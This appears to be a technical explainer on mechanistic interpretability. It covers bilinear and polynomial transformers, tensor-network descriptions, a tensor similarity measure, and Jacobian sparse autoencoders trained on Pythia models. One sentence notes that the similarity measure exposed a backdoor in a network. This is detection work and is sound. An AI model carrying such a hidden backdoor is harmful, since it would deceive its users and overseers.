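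The closest substitute comes from cryptography. Some methods for computing on encrypted data allow only addition and multiplication, so a language model must be converted into a polynomial before it can run on encrypted text. In *PowerSoftmax*, Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024) did this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They replaced the exponentials in softmax with an even power, continued training the model, and then approximated the remaining non-polynomial functions with polynomials. With no examples in the prompt, the original model averaged 53.9% across eight standard tests and the polynomial one 52.9%. With five examples, most scores stayed close, but accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 56.8% to 48.7%.

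So a model restricted to polynomials can keep most of its abilities at this size, but this doesn't show that a bilinear model would. Zimerman and colleagues chose polynomials that closely imitate the original functions, including the MLP's activation function, and they were free to use high degrees. A polynomial of degree 10 can contain products of ten inputs, which a table of pairs can't represent. A bilinear layer is limited to degree 2, which makes it readable but may also make it weaker. Nobody has run the same eight tests on a bilinear model of that size.

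## Can interactions still be read across many layers?

A single bilinear layer can't compute a product of three features, but two stacked layers can. Suppose the first layer multiplies the strengths of negation (n) and sentiment (s) to get p = n·s, and the second multiplies p by a third feature, t. The output is n·s·t, which a table of interactions between pairs of the original inputs can't describe.

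Each further layer can multiply any two outputs of the layer below, so it can double the degree, the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one term. A stack of L bilinear layers has a degree of up to 2^L, or 4,096 for 12 layers. The table shows the effect for layers as wide as those of the small TinyStories model (512, with a hidden width of 2,048). It leaves out attention and counts the constant as an extra input.

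| Bilinear layers | Highest degree | Distinct coefficients per output | Weights in all the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131,841 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 billion | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 8 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 9.4 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 10⁶⁹⁶ | 38 million |

### Residual connections mix the degrees

A transformer layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a residual connection. Let B₁(a, b) be the result of applying the first layer's symmetric interaction tensor to two vectors a and b, so that the layer's output is B₁(x, x). Two layers then give

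h = x + B₁(x, x)

z = h + B₂(h, h) = x + B₁(x, x) + B₂(x, x) + 2B₂(x, B₁(x, x)) + B₂(B₁(x, x), B₁(x, x))

The five terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The product n·s·t belongs to the fourth term, where the second layer multiplies p, which the first layer computed, by t, which the residual connection carried past the first layer. Without residual connections or constants, the second layer would receive only products of pairs of inputs and could output only terms of degree 4.

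A single layer's table can therefore be misleading. For example, if the first layer adds n·s to an output direction and the second subtracts it, both tables show a strong interaction, but the two cancel and the whole network has no n·s term.

In a stack of any depth without biases or normalisation, the pair terms are the sum of all the layers' tables. An analyst can read these terms exactly, but they may not be the ones that matter, because higher-degree terms grow faster with the input. Doubling every input multiplies a pair term by 4 and a term of degree 8 by 256. Expanding three layers in the same way gives 20 terms, and expanding six, the depth of the TinyStories model, gives about 359 million.

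### Softmax and normalisation break the polynomial

All this assumes that the network is a polynomial, but an ordinary transformer isn't one, even with bilinear MLPs. Softmax attention takes the exponential of each earlier token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential isn't a polynomial, and the division makes the weight on one token depend on the scores of all the others.

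In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey analyzed a one-layer transformer by taking the attention weights as given. The later study of word patterns in a one-layer model did the same. With eight heads, the MLP's input has nine sources (the current token and one per head), which form 45 pairs, counting each source paired with itself. Each pair has its own table. Sharkey left the formulas for deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". In those models, the attention weights of later layers depend on interactions in earlier ones, so taking them as given leaves part of the computation out of the analysis.

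Normalisation is hard to leave out. Doubling the input of a bilinear layer multiplies its output by 4. With two layers the factor is 16, and with three it is 256. *Normalisation*, part of an online tutorial on these networks, warns that stacking even a few layers therefore makes training extremely unstable. Dividing by an average over many inputs doesn't protect against exceptional ones, so networks usually divide each input by its own length. For a single layer without biases, this only multiplies the output by one overall factor. In a stack with residual connections, each layer adds rescaled terms to terms it has not rescaled, so the relative weights of terms of different degrees change from input to input.

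Researchers have avoided this problem in small models. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average that becomes a fixed number after training and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. They trained stacks of up to four layers this way, so the tutorial's warning doesn't always hold. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalised their language model only once, before the final word scores, using the size of the first token's activations. This multiplies all the scores for a text by the same number, and everything before that step is still a polynomial.

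*TensorLens* (2026) represents an ordinary transformer as a single tensor that covers attention, MLPs, normalisation and residual connections, but the tensor is different for every input. Such a description can turn n·s into "3 times n" on an input where s is 3. This is correct for that input, but it no longer shows that n and s interact, because it replaces s with its value.

### Bilinear attention

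Bilinear attention, the replacement for softmax mentioned earlier, keeps the whole network polynomial. Each head has two sets of queries and keys, and the weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is the product of two scores:

A(i, j) = (q₁(i) · k₁(j)) (q₂(i) · k₂(j))

Both q's are linear functions of token i's activations, and both k's are linear functions of token j's. The head then multiplies the attention weight by a linear function of token j's activations and adds up the results. Each term has five factors, so the degree is 5. A bilinear MLP after such a head doubles the degree to 10, and 12 transformer layers can reach degree 10¹², or a trillion.

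These attention weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Changing one earlier token doesn't change a head's weights on the other tokens, so each token's contribution is easier to separate than with softmax.

The drawback is a limit on rank. If a head is two numbers wide, with q₁ = (a₁, a₂) and q₂ = (b₁, b₂), the two queries act together like one query with four entries: a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. The keys combine in the same way. In general, a head of width d behaves like a linear one of width d², so its table of weights has rank at most d². For a width of 128, every token's attention pattern is a mixture of at most 16,384 basic patterns. A softmax table can have a rank as high as the number of tokens. (Both limits apply before the model masks out later tokens.)

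The same rewriting explains the reduced computation on long texts described in the previous section. The model can combine the enlarged keys with the values first, then apply each query to the result. Both this reduction and the rank limit begin at d² tokens. The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has heads 32 wide, so its threshold is 1,024 tokens. They trained it on stretches of 512 tokens, where neither applies.

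### Keeping the table in pieces

Some calculations don't require writing out all 10⁶⁹⁶ coefficients, which would be impossible. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) explains that a table relating s sources, each with n possible values, has n^s entries. A tensor network replaces this table with a graph of small tables. A connection between two of them means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products, as in matrix multiplication.

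A stack of bilinear layers forms a tree. Each layer takes two copies of the layer below, so a 12-layer tree ends in 4,096 copies of the input. Because the copies of a layer are identical, 12 small tables are enough to store the whole tree. Residual connections fit into the tree too, since x is the product of x and the constant 1.

Looking up a single coefficient is harder with more than one layer. In one layer, any coefficient comes directly from the weights. In two layers, a product of four different inputs can arise in three ways, so its coefficient is a sum over all three: (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄), (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄) and (x₁x₄)(x₂x₃). For eight inputs in three layers there are 315 groupings, and for 16 inputs in four layers there are about 639 million.

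### Ranking the dimensions of a deep stack

Dooms and colleagues use the tree to find which hidden dimensions matter to the whole network. Their algorithm starts at the input and rewrites each layer's tensor so that its rows are orthogonal and have length 1, moving whatever is left over into the next layer. It then works back from the output and, at each connection between layers, computes a matrix of how strongly pairs of dimensions contribute to the final table. The eigenvectors of this matrix become the new dimensions, ranked by their eigenvalues. Only the last step, which drops the lowest-ranked dimensions, changes what the network computes.

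They could drop about 70% of the dimensions in their three-layer house-number classifier without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. After this rewriting, the tables of the first two layers were sparse, while the last layer's table was denser and combined many of the patterns from the first two layers.

This is the best evidence that an analyst can read patterns through several bilinear layers, but the network used little of its depth. The first two layers were almost linear, and a one-layer version scored 83.8%, compared with 85.4% for three layers. Recognising these digits apparently takes little more than pairwise interactions. (ReLU networks of the same depths scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal.) If the lower layers really multiplied features together, an analyst couldn't treat them as linear when tracing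 the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

Their method also guarantees that the relative error of the whole table stays below ε if each connection loses at most a share ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of its matrix's squared size, where L is the number of layers. The guarantee weakens with depth, as the divisor is 15 for three layers and 8,191 for twelve. It does not cover accuracy on real images. Memory is a more immediate problem, because the method builds each layer's full interaction tensor, whose size grows with the cube of the width.

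### Comparing whole networks

The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, which exposed the backdoor in an earlier section, avoids that cube. To compare two networks' full tables without writing out either one, they keep a matrix G of how much each dimension of one network overlaps with each dimension of the other. G starts as the identity matrix, since both networks receive the same inputs. Suppose a hidden unit in the first network has rows w and v, and one in the second has rows w′ and v′. Up to a constant factor, their overlap is

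(w·Gw′)(v·Gv′) + (w·Gv′)(v·Gw′)

Combining these overlaps using both networks' output weights gives G for the next layer. The second product in the formula accounts for units that match except that their branches are swapped. Suppose two networks both compute n·s, but w reads n and v reads s in one, while w reads s and v reads n in the other. The first product is then 0 and the second is 1.

For two 12-layer stacks with the layer size in the table above, this takes roughly 150 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second.

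Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity is 1 if and only if two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. But the proof requires averaging each table over every ordering of its inputs, which is feasible only for shallow networks. For a stack of layers, they average within each layer and treat this as enough to compare networks with the same layered structure.

Two deep networks can compute the same function and still have a low similarity score, although a score of 1 still proves that they match. For example, suppose one two-layer network computes (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). The functions are identical, but no first-layer unit in one network overlaps with any in the other, so G is zero after one layer and the similarity is 0. This is probably less of a problem for successive versions of one network, which are likely to group their inputs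 similarly, than for networks trained separately.

Most of the experiments used a single layer, where the problem doesn't arise. In one, a bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113 from 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised the training pairs, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from chance to perfect only later, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The tensor comparison showed that the layer kept reorganising after the jump. This agreed with a separate measurement of the frequencies the layer used for addition, which settled only near the end of training.

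Another experiment tested whether scores based on Gaussian inputs also predict how similarly networks behave on other data. Small networks learned to find the second-largest of four numbers drawn from nine different distributions. For eight of the distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9. For the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, it was 0.61. That number was never the correct answer, so many of the network's weights affected the score without affecting the answer. Language could be more like this ninth case, because real text covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

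The only deeper test is the two-layer language model from the section on language models. It has no MLPs, and nearly three quarters of its 2.9 million parameters are in the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Its degree can reach 25, so the calculation worked on a table far too large to write out. But the calculation hasn't yet been tried on a deep transformer that combines bilinear attention with bilinear MLPs.

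### Is this reading or only comparing?

The exponential growth in terms makes it impossible to read a deep network from a list of them, but a short factored description can be far more readable. For example, a 12-layer stack could compute (1 + x₁ + … + x₅₁₂)^4096, which has about 10⁶⁹⁶ terms when expanded but can be described as adding up the inputs and 1, then squaring the total twelve times.

Trained networks don't come with such a description, though. Their factored form is their weights, which are what the analyst was trying to read. Finding a shorter factored form is hard even for a single tensor. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, computing the smallest number of simple pieces that add up to a given tensor is NP-hard, and for a fixed number of pieces, a best approximation may not exist.

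So far, researchers have mostly computed the size, similarity or importance of large parts of the table across layers. These results can help detect a change or prune a network, but they don't show which features combine to produce an output. An experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues comes closer. They trained a house-number classifier on the digits 0 to 8, continued its training with 9 included, and subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. They used the difference as a template for "has learned 9". Another network, which had started from different random weights, became less similar to this template when they removed 9 from its training data, and the similarity recovered when they put 9 back. An analyst can therefore look for a known change in another network, but still has to know what the change means.

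The same arithmetic could measure interactions directly, using four versions of a network: one intact, one with feature i removed from the input, one with feature j removed, and one with both removed. Adding the first and last and subtracting the other two leaves exactly the terms that contain both features, with or without others. The layer-by-layer calculation could then estimate the total size of those terms from the weights alone. The estimate wouldn't show whether the interaction is positive or negative, or which other features are involved. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't report a measurement of this kind.

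Analysts can also read each layer separately instead of composing them. The product n·s·t is hard to find in a table of degree 4, but easy to read in two steps if p has a recognisable meaning, such as "not bad". The first layer's table lists the pair n and s, and the second layer's lists the pair p and t. This requires SAEs between the layers, and their reconstruction errors pass through every later layer. The negation circuit of Pearce and colleagues lies within one layer. Tracing a longer chain is practical only if each latent depends on few others. If every latent has ten important pairs of inputs, tracing one latent back through three layers can involve 4,210 pairs.

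## How does a Jacobian sparse autoencoder thin out the links between features?

Tracing a feature back through several layers is practical only if each latent depends on few others. Ordinary SAE training doesn't encourage this, because it optimizes only for reconstructing activations from a few active latents, not for how the latents before an MLP connect to the latents after it. To train a Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE), Farnik and colleagues train two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and penalize strong links between their latents. The language model's weights stay fixed.

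The method depends on there being many usable dictionaries for the same activations, so that its penalty can steer training towards those with fewer strong links. Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs trained from different random starting points disagree on most of their latents, so there must be many such dictionaries.

On Lucy Farnik's post announcing the method, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, one reader asked why anyone would sparsify the autoencoders' computation instead of the language model's, for example by pruning its weights. Pruning produces a different model, whereas a JSAE describes the original computation in different terms. Links between features can also stay dense even when the weights between neurons are sparse, because a feature usually spreads over many neurons.

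Farnik and colleagues compare a function with 5 arguments to one with 32,000, which is the size of a whole dictionary. On any one token, TopK with k = 32 already limits an output latent to 32 active inputs, with or without the Jacobian penalty. The penalty is meant to reduce those 32 to a handful. With five, an analyst would have 10 pairs of inputs to examine instead of 496. But the penalty applies to each token separately, so an output latent could have five strong links on every token and still depend on thousands of input latents across a dataset, if those five change from token to token.

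Training uses ordinary text, so researchers don't have to choose a task first. Most methods for finding circuits start from prompts for one task and a measure of success on it, but Farnik and colleagues point out that researchers can't go through every task a language model performs.

### The objective

Everything between the two sets of latents forms one function:

z_out = Encode(MLP(Decode(TopK(z_in))))

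Decode belongs to the first SAE and Encode to the second. The Jacobian J of this function is the table of all its links, with one row for each output latent and one column for each input latent:

J(a, b) = ∂z_out(a) / ∂z_in(b)

If x and y are the MLP's real input and output, and x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions, the training loss for one token is

Loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σₐ Σ_b |J(a, b)|

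The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions. The third adds up the sizes of all the links. At most k² of them can be nonzero, so dividing by k² turns the sum into an average over the possible links. λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and weaker links. At λ = 0 the third term disappears and the loss trains two ordinary, independent SAEs, which are a convenient control. The loss doesn't penalize the latents' activity because TopK already limits how many are active.

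A Jacobian sparse autoencoder penalises the sum of the links' absolute values rather than the number of links, because a count changes only in jumps and gradient-based training can't reduce it gradually. The sum pushes weak links towards zero as hard as strong ones, but it also shrinks strong links that the analyst would rather keep. According to Farnik's post, the team tried about a dozen penalties and found that one called SCAD, which stops pushing on links once they are large, did slightly better, but they kept the absolute values for simplicity.

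The penalty controls only the total, so it doesn't directly limit how many inputs each output latent has. With two latents on each side, the Jacobians [[2, 0], [0, 2]] and [[2, 2], [0, 0]] have the same penalty. Each output latent has one input in the first, while in the second one output latent has both inputs and the other has none.

### From a trillion entries to a thousand

Farnik and colleagues give typical sizes of about 32,000 latents in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a training batch. The full Jacobian for one batch then has

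1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 ≈ 1 trillion

entries. At four bytes each, that is about 4 terabytes, and training would need a new table at every step.

Nearly all of these entries involve inactive latents. TopK leaves at most 32 input latents and 32 output latents active on each token, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 links matter per token. Keeping only those links reduces the batch to about a million entries, which take up 4 megabytes.

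This shortcut is the reason the function starts with a TopK. The input latents have already passed through TopK once, so a second pass doesn't change their values, but it does change their derivatives. If a latent for negation is off on some token, then without the second TopK, turning it up slightly would change the MLP's input along the latent's decoder direction. That would change the MLP's output, so the Jacobian would contain a link for the latent. But it would also make 33 latents active, which the SAE can never produce. With the second TopK, a tiny increase in a latent outside the top 32 has no effect, so its derivative is exactly zero.

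### Three matrix products

Even 1,024 derivatives per token would be slow to compute with the automatic differentiation that normally trains neural networks, because it would take a separate backward pass for each of the 32 active output latents. Farnik and colleagues instead derived a formula by hand for MLPs of the classic form, W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. For two active latents, the link is

J(a, b) = Σₕ (e(a)·p(h)) σ′ₕ (w(h)·d(b))

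The sum runs over the neurons h. Reading from the right, w(h)·d(b) is how strongly the decoder direction of input latent b drives neuron h. The slope σ′ₕ is how strongly the neuron responds to a small change on the current token. The last factor, e(a)·p(h), is how strongly the neuron's output drives latent a. (w(h) is the neuron's row in W₁, p(h) is its column in W₂, and e(a) is the encoder direction of the output latent.)

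The formula closely resembles the one for a bilinear layer's interactions, which also sums a product of three factors over the hidden units. In the bilinear formula, all three factors are fixed and the result describes a pair of inputs, whereas in the Jacobian formula the slope depends on the token and the result describes one input.

For all the active latents at once, the formula becomes

J = A S C, where A = E W₂ and C = W₁ D

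E holds the encoder directions of the active output latents, and D holds the decoder directions of the active input latents. S is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the neurons' activation functions, so multiplying by it only rescales each row of C. That leaves three full matrix products to compute: A = E W₂, C = W₁ D, and A times the rescaled C.

The last of these products takes k² multiplications per neuron. The smallest model that Farnik and colleagues studied, Pythia-70m, has an MLP with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons, so the product needs about 2.1 million multiplications per token, as many as running the MLP itself. The other two depend on the token only through which latents are active, so software can compute them once per training step for the whole dictionaries and pick out the rows and columns each token needs.

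### A two-by-two example

Suppose there are two active input latents, two neurons and two active output latents, with

A = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and C = [[1, 0], [3, 1]]

If the neurons are ReLUs, each has a slope of 1 when on and 0 when off. When both are on, S is the identity matrix, so J = AC = [[7, 2], [3, 1]]. The entry 7 links the first input latent to the first output latent, and is the sum of two routes, 1 × 1 through the first neuron and 2 × 3 through the second. The entries of J add up to 13, so with k = 2 and λ = 1, the penalty is 13/4.

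If only the first neuron is on, every route through the second disappears. One link of size 1 remains, and the penalty falls to 1/4. The dictionaries and the MLP's weights are the same in both cases, so a JSAE's links can change from token to token, unlike a bilinear layer's coefficients.

Training can't change W₁ or W₂, but it can change A and C by moving the dictionaries' directions. Suppose it finds new decoder directions for the input latents that give C = [[1, −2], [0, 1]]:

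| Neurons on | J with the old directions | Penalty | J with the new directions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | [[7, 2], [3, 1]] | 13/4 | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 2/4 |
| First only | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | 1/4 | [[1, −2], [0, 0]] | 3/4 |
| Second only | [[6, 2], [3, 1]] | 12/4 | [[0, 2], [0, 1]] | 3/4 |

When both neurons are on, each output latent now depends on exactly one input latent. But when only the first is on, the new directions do worse than the old ones. No choice of directions is best for every pattern of active neurons, so training has to find one that keeps the penalty low across the mixture of tokens. The directions must also keep reconstruction errors small, which may rule out the new ones.

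The models in these experiments use GELU, whose slope changes gradually from about 0 to about 1. The slope is 0.5 when a neuron's input is zero, so the neuron then contributes half as much to each link as it would with a slope of 1.

### Training the pair

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on three models from Pythia, a family of open research language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They normally trained each pair of autoencoders on 300 million tokens from The Pile. Most dictionaries had 32 or 64 times as many latents as the model has activations. At 64 times, a dictionary for the largest model had 65,536 latents. They generally set λ to 1, or to 0.5 for the main experiments on the largest model, and phased it in over the first 5% of training.

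(They give the batch size as 4,096 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That would leave only about 36 training steps, so they must mean 4,096 tokens, which gives about 73,000.)

The training procedure rescales each decoder direction to length 1 after every step. This is common practice for SAEs, but here it also prevents training from lowering the penalty through scaling alone. Without it, training could halve every output latent's activity and double the length of its decoder direction. The reconstruction would be the same and every derivative would be half as large, so the penalty would fall by half without removing any links.

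The first design chained the two SAEs together. The input SAE reconstructed x, the MLP ran on the reconstruction x̂, and the output SAE learned to reconstruct the MLP's output. Training was unstable because every change in the input SAE changed the output SAE's training data. At the start, the input SAE produced nothing meaningful, so the output SAE had nothing meaningful to learn from. The instability also spread back to the input SAE through the Jacobian penalty.

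Farnik and colleagues ran the MLP on the real activations x and trained the output SAE on the real output y. This gives each SAE a fixed target, and only the Jacobian penalty connects the two. The researchers also consider this more faithful to the model, since both SAEs learn from activations that actually pass through it.

The definition of a link starts from the latents, so it describes the MLP at the reconstruction x̂. This leaves a small mismatch with the MLP's slopes at the real activations. For example, if a neuron's input is 0.1 with the real activations and −0.1 with the reconstruction, the two slopes are about 0.58 and 0.42 for a GELU neuron, and 1 and 0 for a ReLU neuron. The mismatch matters less as the reconstruction improves.

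The Jacobian penalty adds little to training time. Farnik and colleagues trained ten JSAE pairs and ten standard SAEs on Pythia-70m, using 100 million tokens and a single consumer graphics card. A JSAE pair took 72 minutes on average and a standard SAE took 33. Studying links across an MLP requires two SAEs anyway, which would take 66 minutes, so the penalty added about 9%. Farnik and colleagues report timings only for Pythia-70m, the smallest model they used.

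### The difference from a transcoder

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse approximation, whose input and output are still ordinary dense activations. A JSAE keeps the real MLP, including its dense hidden neurons, and represents the MLP's input and output with sparse features. According to Farnik and colleagues, a transcoder latent is evidence that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a JSAE link is evidence that an output feature was computed from a few particular input features.

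A transcoder may produce outputs similar to those of the MLP it imitates but compute them differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. They compared the Jacobian of each transcoder with that of its MLP, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two Jacobians are proportional. The similarity was only about 0.3. Almost all of it came from transcoder latents that closely copied single neurons of the original MLP, and the other latents reached only about 0.05 on their own.

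Part of this shortfall comes from using few active units. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's most active neurons, without any training, the similarity in the later layers was about as low or somewhat higher. Still, a transcoder's links can differ a good deal from the MLP's. A JSAE avoids this error because its links are derivatives of the real MLP. However, they cover only the directions in the two dictionaries, so whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct has no links.

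Because a JSAE keeps the real MLP, its links have no equivalent of the fixed part that Dunefsky and colleagues built into a transcoder's connections. In the two-by-two example, the link of 7 became a link of 1 when one neuron switched off. An analyst who wants to make a general statement about two latents therefore has to average over data.

Farnik and colleagues say the two methods address such different questions that there is not yet a meaningful way to compare them numerically. A reader of the announcement disagreed that they were fundamentally different, since both are meant to find interpretable circuits, and wanted to see the circuits from each method side by side. This comparison would be worth making even without a common score, for example by checking whether both methods identify the same inputs for a well-understood output feature.

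### Built-in restrictions

The formula covers one MLP at a time. Its inputs are the values that enter W₁, which the model has already normalised, so it avoids the problem that normalisation causes for the interaction tables of Pearce and colleagues. Attention is much harder to include because it connects token positions. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues estimate in *SCALAR* (2025) that the full Jacobian of one attention layer in GPT-2 small would take 2.25 terabytes for a single text of 1,024 tokens. Even including the normalisation step and residual connection around an MLP required them to replace normalisation with a function that acts on each activation separately.

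The MLP also has to be of the older, ungated kind found in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Prox* (2026) describes gated designs as having largely superseded it, so the published formula doesn't fit most recent models. Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy, and the algebra supports them. In a gated layer, a hidden unit computes (w·x) σ(v·x), and a small step along a decoder direction d changes it at the rate

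σ(v·x)(w·d) + (w·x) σ′(v·x)(v·d)

The Jacobian of a gated MLP has two terms where that of the older MLP has one, and both take little compute. It is less clear whether the penalty would work as well. A commenter on the announcement pointed to evidence that transcoders do worse on gated models and suggested that JSAEs might too.

Finally, the implementation requires TopK. With another activation rule, the number of active latents would vary, and so would the size of each token's Jacobian. A token with 20 active latents on each side has 400 possible links, and one with 50 has 2,500. Software can pad the smaller Jacobians, but the designer must then decide whether the second token should count about six times as much in the penalty as the first, or the same. TopK avoids this choice because every token has k² possible links. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that TopK sometimes produces latents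 that are active on a large share of tokens, and these are usually harder to interpret.

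## What did the Jacobian penalty achieve, and what can a derivative miss?

In all three Pythia models, Farnik and colleagues found far fewer strong links with the Jacobian penalty than without it. Training never makes a link between two active latents exactly zero, so they counted how many of the 1,024 possible links on each token exceeded a small threshold, such as 0.01, and averaged the counts over 10 million tokens.

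In layer 15 of the 410-million-parameter model, the MLP they studied most closely, the median value of an active input latent was 2.5. Removing a latent with that value changes an output latent by only about 0.025 through a link of 0.01, while the output latents in their examples reached values between about 0.6 and 7. Weak links can still add up, since 30 such links acting in the same direction would change the output latent by about 0.75.

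### The cost of a stronger penalty

With a small λ, a JSAE pair performs much like two ordinary SAEs. As λ grows, the links weaken and the reconstructions get worse. Farnik and colleagues found the best compromise at about 0.5 for the largest model and about 1 for the smallest, and quality dropped above 1. At these settings, the language model performed only slightly worse with the JSAEs' reconstructions than with those of ordinary SAEs.

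Almost all of the damage was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why. The formula for a link suggests one possible reason. Training keeps the decoder directions at a fixed length, but it can still weaken every link by 10% by shortening the output encoder's directions by 10%. The output latents then become too small, and so does the reconstruction. The input SAE can't weaken the links this way, because it affects them through its decoder directions, whose length is fixed.

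JSAE latents seem about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues scored them using fuzzing, in which a language model writes an explanation of a latent from examples of text that activate it. A model is then given other text with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlights fit the explanation. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs got similar scores on every odd-numbered layer of the largest model and every layer of the smallest.

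However, similar scores are weak evidence, as three of the same researchers had shown a month earlier. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with their normal weights and on copies with random weights. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores for the two overlapped. The latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. Such latents are easy to describe but reveal little about what the model has learned. The scores separated trained from random weights better in small models such as Pythia-70m, so they carry some information in the JSAE experiments. But they measure latents one at a time, while a JSAE is meant to make the links between latents readable.

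### Sparser or only smaller?

Counting links above a threshold has an obvious weakness. If training halved every link, fewer would exceed 0.01, but each output latent would depend on its inputs in the same proportions as before. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing several norms, which are different ways of measuring the total size of a list of numbers. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and the L4 norm is the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers. The higher the power, the more the largest entries dominate. Here is how the norms respond to four links:

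| Links | L1 | L2 | L4 | Largest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 4.36 | 4.01 | 4 |
| All halved: 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.18 | 2.01 | 2 |
| Weak ones reduced: 4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

Shrinking every entry of a Jacobian lowers all its norms by the same proportion, whereas removing weak entries lowers L1 the most and leaves the higher norms nearly unchanged. The JSAEs' Jacobians mostly showed the second pattern, so although they shrank slightly overall, most of the change was a real increase in sparsity. This is good evidence that the penalty works as intended, though it comes from a single layer of the smallest model.

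The same problem affects another of their main results. They also trained JSAEs and ordinary SAEs on copies of the models with random weights, reasoning that a tool for finding learned computation should work better on a network that has learned something. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained models. Ordinary SAEs showed some of this difference too, but adding the penalty increased sparsity much more in a trained model than in a random one.

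A commenter on the announcement, jacob_drori, objected that the trained MLPs might just produce smaller outputs. If training only multiplied an MLP's output by a small constant, every link would shrink and the MLP would look sparser by the threshold count. Heap and colleagues had given each random matrix the same mean and variance as the trained one, and if Farnik and colleagues did the same, such a simple rescaling is unlikely. But the outputs could still differ in scale, because they also depend on how a layer's matrices line up with one another.

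Scale can also affect training. If a random MLP's outputs were ten times larger, its squared reconstruction error would be about 100 times larger and its links about ten times larger, so the same λ would make the penalty ten times weaker relative to the error. Rescaling the activations to a common size before training would prevent this.

The comment also raised a subtler problem. Suppose an output feature depends on one input feature, and someone doubles all activations along the output feature's direction. In a retrained SAE, the output feature would be twice as strong, so the link would double even though the computation is the same. Dividing by an overall norm doesn't correct this, because only some of the links change. In the discussion under *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik agreed with much of the criticism, suggested dividing by the L4 norm or the largest link, and said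 the comparison with random weights wasn't really a central claim. The abstract of the July 2025 ICML version still presents it as one of the main results. The comparison would be more convincing if the norm test were also applied to the random models.

### Large changes to one latent

A link is a derivative, so it could be zero at a latent's current value even if a large change in that latent would affect the output. Farnik and colleagues therefore took individual pairs of active latents, varied the input latent over a wide range (usually 0 to 5) and recorded the output latent, while keeping all other input latents at their actual values.

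In a sample of 10,000 such functions, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were flat at zero up to some point, then jumped and continued as a straight line. The remaining 2% had other shapes, most of them only slightly curved. JSAEs had a noticeably larger share of straight lines than ordinary SAEs.

They also subtracted 1 from the input latent, a large change when the median value is 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs in layer 15 of the largest model, the output latent changed by almost exactly the size of the link. This figure can be higher than 88% because a function with a jump is still predictable when the change doesn't cross the jump.

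Most links in a JSAE are close to zero, so a large part of the 97.7% is probably correct predictions that almost nothing would happen. Those predictions are still valuable, because an analyst who ignores weak links needs to know that doing so is safe. A separate figure for strong links would better show whether they can be trusted as measurements.

### Latents near the TopK cutoff

In layer 3 of the smallest model, 97.5% of pairs matched the prediction and 0.4% were scattered outliers. The remaining 2.1% had a link near zero but a large change in the output latent. In these pairs, the input latent was just above the function's jump, and subtracting 1 moved it to the flat part.

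The MLP is continuous, so the jump must come from the output SAE's TopK rule. Suppose an output latent has a value of 3, its derivative with respect to the input is 0.1, and the strongest latent outside the top 32 has a value of 2.95. Subtracting 1 from the input lowers the output latent to 2.9, so it drops out of the top 32 and TopK sets it to zero. The output latent therefore falls by 3, rather than the 0.1 expected from the derivative.

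The latent at 2.95 then takes the free place and jumps from zero. The check misses this second error because Farnik and colleagues sampled only output latents that were already active.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied these jumps in ordinary TopK SAEs. Researchers use an attribution graph, a table of derivatives between the latents of one layer and those of the next, to predict the effect of changing a latent. In five public pairs of SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change.

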